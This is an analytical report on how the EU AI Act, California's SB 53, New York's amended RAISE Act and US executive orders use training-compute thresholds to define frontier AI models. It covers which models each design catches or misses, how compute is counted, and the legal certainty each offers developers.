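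The final act gives the Department of Technology a weaker role. The department must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. In its recommendations, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The 10^26 figure stays until legislators pass an amendment, even if the department concludes that it is badly out of date. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

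A developer can still dispute the facts. If the Attorney General sued it for a penalty, it could argue that its model used only 9.5 × 10^25 operations, that the model was built for one narrow task, or that its revenue was below $500 million. Unlike a provider in the EU, it could not argue that a general model just over the threshold was too weak to be dangerous.

Developers apply the test to themselves, so California will not necessarily know which companies are covered. The act does not require developers to register or notify the state when they cross the threshold, and their transparency reports do not have to include training compute.

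### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York has passed two versions of its law, and commentaries sometimes mix them up. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), she and legislative leaders had already agreed on amendments that would replace much of it, a common arrangement in New York. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

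The 2025 text defined a frontier model in two ways. The first, which resembled the final version of SB 1047, required more than 10^26 operations and, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, compute costs above $100 million. The second covered distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million, even if it did not reach 10^26 operations. The main duties fell on "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

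The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces this article of the state's business law. Its definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer follow SB 53 almost word for word. It drops the cost tests and the distillation clause, so a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

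New York's amended RAISE Act still uses a compute threshold, because only someone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can be a frontier developer, whatever their revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with one based on revenue. That is accurate for that definition, but a reader could take it to mean that the compute threshold is gone altogether. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* sets out the "either/or" definition from the 2025 text, which no longer applies.

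The two versions cover different companies. If a start-up with $200 million in revenue spends $150 million on compute to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it is a large developer under the 2025 text. Under the amended text it is an ordinary frontier developer, with lighter duties and no civil penalties for breaking them. If a company with $10 billion in revenue trains its only large model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million (roughly the cost of that much compute on Heim and Koessler's estimate), the 2025 text does not cover it, but the amended text makes it a large frontier developer.

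The 2025 text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, about 19 March 2026. A week later, Hochul signed the amendments, which moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the original definitions seem to have been in force for that week.

#### Where New York still differs from California

The amended act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a public research consortium. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties for large frontier developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

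New York will also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but the list won't show which companies should have filed and did not. The office can decide what information the statement must contain, so it could ask for training compute. The provision on penalties for failing to file mistakenly refers to a "large frontier model", which the act does not define. Lawmakers presumably meant a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer.

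The office has more power than any agency has under SB 53, but it probably cannot change the trigger. It may make rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The act does not expressly allow it to change the definitions, and a rule that replaced 10^26 with another figure would contradict the statute. From 1 January 2028, the office must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act, which the legislature can adopt or ignore.

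### Could federal law displace the state triggers?

SB 53 gives way where federal law preempts (overrides) it. In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would preempt them. But an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court's finding that the statute conflicts with existing federal law. In November 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) still listed New York's definitions as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

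If Congress adopts a definition of a frontier model without preempting SB 53, California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of the state law allow. A federal definition could therefore influence the state's threshold, but the California legislature would still have to make the change.

The federal government has moved towards testing capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Order 14409, which calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether an AI system is a "covered frontier model" based on its cyber capabilities. Such a test could cover an efficient model trained with little compute, which SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cannot. However, outsiders cannot check a classified test, whereas they can estimate a model's training compute.

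The consequences of coverage are also mild. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Developers can decline, so a mistake about which models are covered harms them less than it would under a law with penalties.

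### The instruments side by side

The table includes the AI Act for comparison. "Facts only" means a developer can dispute the compute figure or another condition, but cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model is weak or safe.

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the threshold | Can a developer contest coverage? | Can an authority add a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
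| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose model | Commission, by delegated act | Yes, by rebutting the presumption | Yes, by designation |
| Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None in the interim test | Department of Commerce | Facts only | No |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, from 2027 | Facts only | No |
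| SB 53 (signed 2025) | 10^26, cumulative | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for full duties and penalties | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Facts only | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced March 2026) | 10^26; none for distilled models | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distilled models | Legislature | Facts only | No |
| RAISE Act, amended (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26, cumulative | Foundation model; link to New York; revenue above $500 million for full duties and penalties | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2028 | Facts only | No |

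## Which models does each design catch or miss today?

Nobody outside the AI companies has a complete list of the models above either threshold. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of AI models and estimates their training compute from whatever developers disclose. Epoch has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. It believes another 22 are below that level but cannot rule out that some exceed it.

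The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now. Developers announced about two models of this size a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The two clear cases are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, and it describes Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be a third case. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for it, but labels that figure speculative and thinks the true one is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Opus 4 is a frontier model under California law.

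### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure. With OpenAI's o3, for instance, Epoch reasons only that the company probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and that the company had enough chips for a run of this size.

If a developer discloses the number of parameters and the amount of data, Epoch can estimate training compute with the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Many developers disclose neither, and Epoch then often estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question, then takes the median result across the benchmarks.

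To check this method, Epoch applied it to models whose compute it already knew, each time leaving the tested model out of the curve. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

The method is also likely to overestimate the compute used to train unusually efficient models, because they get high scores with little compute. Compute thresholds tend to miss strong models of this kind, but Epoch's list may include a few of them by mistake. Epoch limits the problem by fitting its curves only to relatively efficient models, and it does not use the method for reasoning models such as o3.

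There are no public compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding parameter counts and dataset sizes. A model's quality is not a reliable guide to its compute either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Public evidence supports a count of at least two. That count omits unannounced models, even though training one that large is enough to make a company a frontier developer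 under SB 53.

### The claim that no model reaches 10^26

Brookings' explainer *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current foundation model meets SB 53's compute threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". Epoch's estimates contradict both claims. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed the law, and its estimated training compute is more than four times the threshold. Epoch considers its most reliable estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and even a third of the Grok 3 estimate, about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would exceed the threshold.

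Other models were not far below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so about 56% more compute would have made it a frontier model. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the threshold in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

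Brookings also says the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. This count is hard to reconcile with its claim about the threshold, because revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer. Five to eight may well be a fair guess at how many companies have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. But the examples leave out xAI, the company with the strongest public evidence of having done so.

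### Six cases

The table shows how the three laws would apply to six models if each model reached the market now, its developer reported the compute honestly, and it had the necessary link to the EU, California or New York. For New York, the table uses the amended RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027. According to Maldonado, Illinois has also adopted California's definition, in SB 315.

| Model | EU | California | New York |
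|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, large company | Covered; rebuttal very unlikely | Covered, full duties | Covered, full duties |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | Covered, but the provider has a good case for rebuttal | Not covered | Not covered |
| Strong model below 10^25, such as DeepSeek-V3 | Not covered unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26, developer with little revenue | Covered, full duties | Covered, lighter duties | Covered, lighter duties |
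| Narrow model above 10^25 | Not covered if it really is narrow; unclear for video generators | Not covered | Not covered |
| General model at 1.1 × 10^25, well behind the frontier | Covered, but the provider has a strong case for rebuttal | Not covered | Not covered |

The results for California and New York are the same in every row because New York copied California's definitions. All three laws cover the largest training run, the row that includes a model like Grok 4.

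GPT-4 shows the effect of the EU's moving standard. It was among the most advanced models when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but a provider that notified the same model today could easily show that it is now far behind the most advanced models. That provider's case would be slightly weaker than the case of the provider in the last row, whose model barely exceeds the threshold, as Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra do at about 1.1 × 10^25 each on Epoch's estimates.

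DeepSeek-V3 here represents strong models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and it is not on Epoch's list of 33. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably also below 10^25. Yet *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

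Narrow models are the least certain case. Epoch believes that the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 exceed 10^25 FLOP, because users preferred the results of such models to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ability to make video from text is one sign that a model is general-purpose, even though a video generator seems narrow beside a chatbot. Its provider would then have to argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Act does not specify whether being the best at one thing counts as having them. Epoch searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in audio, biology and game-playing and found none, so for now the problem mostly concerns video.

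### Which mistakes each law can correct

In these six cases, only the EU covers models that do not warrant the rules. GPT-4 and the model at 1.1 × 10^25 are no longer close to the frontier, and their providers can use the rebuttal procedure to have them exempted. Rebuttal takes work from both the provider and the Commission, and the provider must meet all the duties until the Commission answers.

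That is tolerable for one or two models, but there could be many. Six of the 33 models on Epoch's list have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, and most of the others date from 2024 or earlier. By mid-2025 the EU's threshold therefore already covered more than the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues recommended. If half the models above the threshold are well behind the frontier, the Commission will have to either accept rebuttals routinely, although the Act treats them as exceptional, or keep weak models in the category.

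All three laws' compute thresholds miss a strong model trained with less than 10^25 operations. In the EU, the Commission can correct this by designating the model, but it has to find the model first, and the extra duties do not apply until it decides. The delay matters most when the developer publishes the model's parameters, as DeepSeek does, because anyone can then download and run it. The Commission can designate such a model later and require the provider to assess its risks, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

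Neither California nor New York can add the model, or a much larger group of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, until the state's legislature changes the law. Epoch gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and 23 of these are in that range, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some are obsolete, but others were among the best in the world in mid-2025. Neither state requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model in this range.

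American statutes can be over-inclusive too, although none of the six cases shows it. A developer that used poor data or outdated methods might train a mediocre general model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and would still have to comply. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The burden is fairly small in California, because a company that can pay for such a training run can also afford to write a report.

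None of the three laws covers a dangerous narrow model, such as a protein-design model that is good at designing toxins, and no authority can add one to their scope.

### The number and the design

Much of the difference between the EU and the American states in the six cases comes from their compute thresholds rather than their legal designs. The EU could use its presumption with a threshold of 10^26, and California could have set its bright line at 10^25. The next table shows what would happen to four general models under each combination, ignoring revenue. The first and last columns show the current laws.

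| Model | Presumption at 10^25 (EU) | Presumption at 10^26 | Bright line at 10^25 | Bright line at 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 5 × 10^24 | Missed unless designated | Missed unless designated | Missed | Missed |
| Weak, 1.1 × 10^25 | Covered unless rebutted | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Strong, 6 × 10^25 | Covered | Missed unless designated | Covered | Missed |
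| Weak, 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered unless rebutted | Covered unless rebutted | Covered | Covered |

Under either design, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP exempts a weak model trained with 1.1 × 10^25, but also a strong one trained with 6 × 10^25. GPT-4 is outside the American laws for the same reason. It used a fifth of the compute that California's statute requires for coverage, and the state did not judge it to be behind the frontier.

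The design determines whether officials can correct a threshold's mistakes in individual cases. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would be the worst design for the weak model at 1.1 × 10^25, because it would cover the model permanently. A low threshold therefore needs a rebuttal process more than a high one does. The American states don't allow rebuttal, but they chose a threshold that hardly any model had reached when they wrote their laws.

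Under the EU's design, the threshold also determines who has to act first. With a threshold of 10^25, the provider of a weak model above it has to show that the model is weak. If the threshold were 10^26, fewer providers would have to do this, but the Commission would have to find and designate every strong model between the two figures. The provider knows far more about its model than the Commission does, which is a reason to leave the first step to the provider and keep the threshold fairly low. But every provider of a weak model above the threshold has to pay for evidence and compliance, even if it successfully rebuts the presumption.

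The developer with little revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold. Its duties are lighter because duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act also depend on the size of the company, not because of the compute threshold or the rebuttal.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, think the law should go further in this direction. In a paper written before Ball joined the White House science office, they propose "entity-based regulation", which would cover a company based on its own characteristics, such as its spending on AI research. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

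They argue that training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do, citing o3-mini as one example. Their more original argument is that many risks do not come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign spy, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above any threshold, and get results that no single one could produce. Or it might have a powerful agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

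Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. American law regulates drugs product by product, because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a trigger based on spending to need fewer updates than one based on compute, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow a budget more easily than a training method.

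An entity-based rule also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. SB 53 makes that decision necessary because it requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any of its models or systems.

Small developers can build dangerous models too, and the sample clause could miss them. It would not cover a start-up that spent $140 million on a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, on Heim and Koessler's low estimate of the price, and perhaps as much again on staff and experiments. Nor would it cover a company that trained a strong model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a small budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they admit that they "do not have any very good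 answer" for that situation. They reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own and need special rules. This is a good reason to regulate large companies, but it does not show that a law can ignore smaller ones.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that spending on a model is an even weaker guide to its performance than training compute. It also warns that a law without any such filter would force every start-up to pay for expensive safety tests. A spending or revenue test spares start-ups that cost, but it assumes that a small company's model needs less attention.

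SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are a compromise between the two approaches. A company's model makes it a frontier developer, and revenue above $500 million then subjects it to the full duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss similar hybrids, in which a model brings a company under rules for its wider activities, and consider them a sensible intermediate step. If the start-up with the 2 × 10^26 model acts in good faith, the lack of civil penalties makes no difference, and the state mainly loses the safety framework and the summaries of risks from internal use.

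Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already calculate it for their accounts, and it gives some indication of whether they can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how much AI research they do. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would stay in California's lighter tier however powerful its models are, provided no affiliate has large revenues. The $1 billion spending test would cover it. A retailer with $10 billion in sales that trains a single model just above 10^26 FLOP faces the full duties in California, but the spending test would probably leave it out.

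The revenue test also catches a fast-growing company late, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a start-up earned $100 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 from a new frontier model, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The EU does not have this delay, because its top category of models does not depend on company revenue.

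## Which design gives developers more legal certainty?

A developer planning a large training run wants to know whether the law will cover the model, whether a model outside the law will stay outside, and how a dispute with the authorities would end. The last two are easier to predict under the fixed American thresholds. The two designs differ less on the first than they appear to, because any compute threshold depends on what the developer has to count, and the European Commission has explained this in far more detail than California or New York.

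*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a company unsure whether it is covered may comply when it doesn't have to or break the law by accident, and that these mistakes harm the public through weaker protection and more litigation. Potential fines are larger in the EU, where they can reach 3% of global turnover, than in California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation.

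### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of two ways of writing a law. A rule settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard leaves a court or an official to decide afterwards. For example, a tax exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees is a rule, and one for "small" firms is a standard. The rule costs more to write because lawmakers have to study the matter and choose a number, but the standard costs more to apply because each firm needs advice on whether it is small and each court has to decide what the word means.

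Which is cheaper overall depends on how often the law applies. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of applying each of them once, and n the number of applications. The rule is cheaper when

n × (s − r) > R − S

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule costs €10 million more to write and saves €250,000 each time somebody applies it. It would recover the extra cost after 40 applications. A speed limit is applied that often within minutes. A frontier AI rule might not recover the cost, since Epoch counted only about two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP in 2024. At that rate, 40 models would take 20 months. If the technology changed so fast that lawmakers had to rewrite the rule every year, each version would apply to only about 24 models and would not recover its extra cost.

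Although a field with few firms and fast change seems to suit a standard, compute thresholds have taken little work to write. California took its figure from Executive Order 14110 and New York copied California, so the extra work was small, at least as long as nobody tried to work out the right number. There are also more applications of the rule than covered models, because a developer below the threshold applies the rule when it checks that it is exempt.

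Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. That favours a rule here, since a developer that knows it will have to protect a model from theft can prepare before training starts.

The EU's presumption combines a rule with a standard. The 10^25 threshold is the rule, and the Commission applies the standard only when a provider contests the presumption or when the Commission considers designating a model. If providers contested five of 40 classifications, the Commission would have to make the expensive assessment for only those five.

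Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, since a rule can run to many pages and a short law can leave a court to fill in the details later. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are short laws of this kind. They fix the compute threshold in advance but leave open much of what counts toward it, so on that point they work partly like standards.

### What counts as training compute

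The annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out the general principle that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what to include and leave out. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has only one sentence on the subject, covering the original training run and the developer's later modifications. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words.

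| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training a separate reward model | Does not count | Unclear |
| Abandoned runs | Probably do not count | Not mentioned |
| The developer's own fine-tuning after release | Counts | Counts |
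| Combining existing models | Training of the combined models counts | Unclear |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Tests and red-teaming | Do not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is the largest gap in the state laws. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another and keep only the best. Under the EU guidelines, a provider that generates 100 examples and trains on ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. The state laws list changes to the model, and writing training data is not obviously one of them. A developer could argue that generating the data is preparation, like collecting books, while the state could argue that it is part of the "computing for the original training run".

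The EU and California both count compute used for reinforcement learning, but they may differ on reward models, which are separate models that developers often train to score the main model's answers. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model. In California it might count as computing "for" reinforcement learning, since developers build reward models for that purpose.

An abandoned run is one that a developer stops because the results are poor or the hardware fails. The EU guidelines don't mention abandoned runs, but they exclude compute that contributes only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. A failed run whose parameters nobody reuses seems to fit that exclusion. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy should count, because the final model builds on it. The state laws refer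 to "the original training run", which most naturally means the run that produced the model. Under those laws, an abandoned run can still make a company a frontier developer if the company intended the run to exceed 10^26 operations.

Both approaches count the developer's later fine-tuning, but under the state laws it can be hard to tell when an update needs a new transparency report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. Large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which gives them some control over the answer. Smaller developers don't have to publish a framework and get no guidance.

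### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission lets providers estimate compute from the hardware or from the architecture of the model. In symbols, the hardware-based estimate for N chips that run for L seconds at a share U of their peak speed H is:

C = N × L × H × U

One of the annex's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumed the chips ran at half their peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which gives a total of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This is just above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. If the chips had run at only 35% of their peak speed, the total would have been 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below 10^23.

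The architecture-based method needs no assumption about how busy the chips were. For many language models, it uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, so the estimate depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. In the annex, a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22.

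The two methods can give different totals even when the developer makes no mistake. To save memory, training software often deletes intermediate results and recalculates them later. Repeating the whole forward calculation adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from six to eight. A count based on what the chips did includes this repeated work, but the formula leaves it out. The EU guidelines allow providers to leave it out. SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer only to the "quantity of computing power" used, which on a literal reading includes the repeated work.

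Numerical precision can cause another error. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The guidelines require providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a provider that trains in 8-bit must use the chip's 8-bit speed. If it used the 16-bit speed with the same utilisation, it would report about half the true total.

### One run on both sides of the line

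Take a company in California that trains a general model with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, on 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^25 operations

The developer uses another 1 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. During pre-training, its computers also repeat the whole forward calculation to save memory, which adds 2.5 × 10^25. SB 53 clearly counts the base pre-training compute and the reinforcement learning, but whether it counts the synthetic data generation and the repeated calculation is open to argument.

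| What the company counts | Total operations | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Pre-training, reinforcement learning and repeated calculations | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All four | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

The company can use the wording of the statute to defend the first total, and the Attorney General can defend any of the others. If California used the EU's method of counting, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the model would be a frontier model. *Legal Considerations* calls it relatively easy to determine with high certainty whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, which is true of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations but not of this one.

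The EU's 30% tolerance for estimates also leaves some uncertainty. A model with an honest estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the EU's threshold. The tolerance does not move the threshold, and the guidelines don't cover what happens when a careful estimate turns out to be too low. Under the guidelines, providers should document their assumptions, and a provider with good records would presumably have a strong argument against a fine.

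The state laws make no allowance for errors in counting compute. They excuse some false statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but they do not excuse a developer that publishes no safety framework because it thought its model was too small. In New York, a court would at least set the penalty according to how severe the violation was.

### Before training starts

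For most runs, developers under either design can tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold. But they often decide how much reinforcement learning to do only after seeing the pre-trained model. The EU therefore makes providers keep a running count of the compute they use. Under the state laws, coverage depends on what the company intends, so a company that plans to use 9 × 10^25 operations and hasn't decided whether to use more is probably not a frontier developer yet, but it might become one later.

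An early answer about whether the law applies matters more in New York than in California, where most duties begin at release. In New York, a large frontier developer must file its disclosure statement before it develops a frontier model in the state. The penalty for filing late is $1,000 a day, so a company that noticed its mistake after 100 days would owe $100,000, a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

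The other conditions in the state laws need interpretation too. Neither act has a test for how "broad" a foundation model's training data must be, or for what makes a "wide range" of tasks. A company that trains a model only to write computer code would have to decide for itself whether programming is one task or many. The EU's category of general-purpose models is just as vague, but the European Commission gives examples of models that fall outside it, such as those that only play chess, forecast the weather or compose music.

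Revenue is easy to measure, but a developer must add the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't define control. A start-up that is 40% owned by a large technology company may therefore not know whether the investor's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold.

### Staying outside the law

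A company whose model used 5 × 10^25 operations can rely on SB 53 not applying to that model, however capable it turns out to be, until the California legislature changes the law. The number is also more secure because it is in a statute. According to *Legal Considerations*, courts can strike down a regulator's definition on several grounds that don't apply to a statute, and a regulator can change its definition more easily than a legislature can change a statute.

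In the EU, a model below 10^25 FLOP can enter the top category without any change to the model, because the Commission can designate it or lower the threshold by a delegated act.

This uncertainty affects some developers more than others. A company with a mediocre model trained on 4 × 10^24 FLOP and few users has little to fear, because the Commission would struggle to justify designating it. A company whose model matches the leaders on much less compute has the most reason to worry, because designation is meant to catch such models. Even that company has some protection, since its extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. It may face new costs, but it will not have been breaking those duties unknowingly.

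### Predicting the outcome of a dispute

A dispute under SB 53 would be about facts and the meaning of a few words. Lawyers for the company in the example above could set out the arguments for and against counting synthetic data. The act gives no California agency a general power to settle the point, so the first binding answer would probably come from a court after the Attorney General had sued.

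New York may give developers more certainty because its new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act. A rule on whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold would clarify it without changing the 10^26 figure. The office could take most of that rule from the EU's annex.

An EU provider can get an official, reasoned answer by contesting the presumption, without waiting to be sued. The AI Office also encourages informal contact while a provider is still training its model. But the answer is hard to predict because the standard of proof is unclear and no decision has been published. Californian developers have nobody to ask, though the question they face is much narrower.

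### How much weight the guidelines carry

Much of the certainty that the EU offers comes from guidelines that the European Commission acknowledges do not bind providers. The Commission also acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but it says each case will need its own assessment.

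A provider that follows the guidelines is fairly safe from action by the Commission. Under general principles of EU law, the Commission cannot simply ignore guidelines it has published, because companies may have relied on them and are entitled to equal treatment. But it can amend or withdraw them for the future, and it warns that its list of compute that providers need not count may change as technology evolves.

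The Court could also read the Act differently from the Commission. Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", whereas the Commission's guidelines require providers to keep counting after release. If a provider releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 1 × 10^24, the model has crossed the threshold on the Commission's reading. The provider could argue before the Court that the count stopped at release.

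The exclusions are also open to challenge. The same recital counts methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and training a reward model seems to be one. If the Court agreed, providers would have to count more compute than the Commission now asks. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding, so neither argument is certain to succeed.

### The 2025 consultation

The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025, inviting people to contribute their practical experience (European Commission, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The AI Office's draft, *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the Obligations of Providers* (2025), stated that it did not prejudge the final decision. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the AI Office defended training compute in the draft as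 an imperfect proxy but "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

The boundaries of the rules evidently mattered to companies beyond those that train the largest models. AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, welcomed the chance to comment in its *Consultation Response* (2025), though its members are mostly users of AI models.

The draft guidelines presumed that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training compute exceeded 10^22 FLOP. The final version raised this threshold tenfold, to 10^23. The final guidelines don't attribute particular changes to industry or civil society, but the European Commission explained that its examples of smaller models came from universities and research non-profits, and that it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

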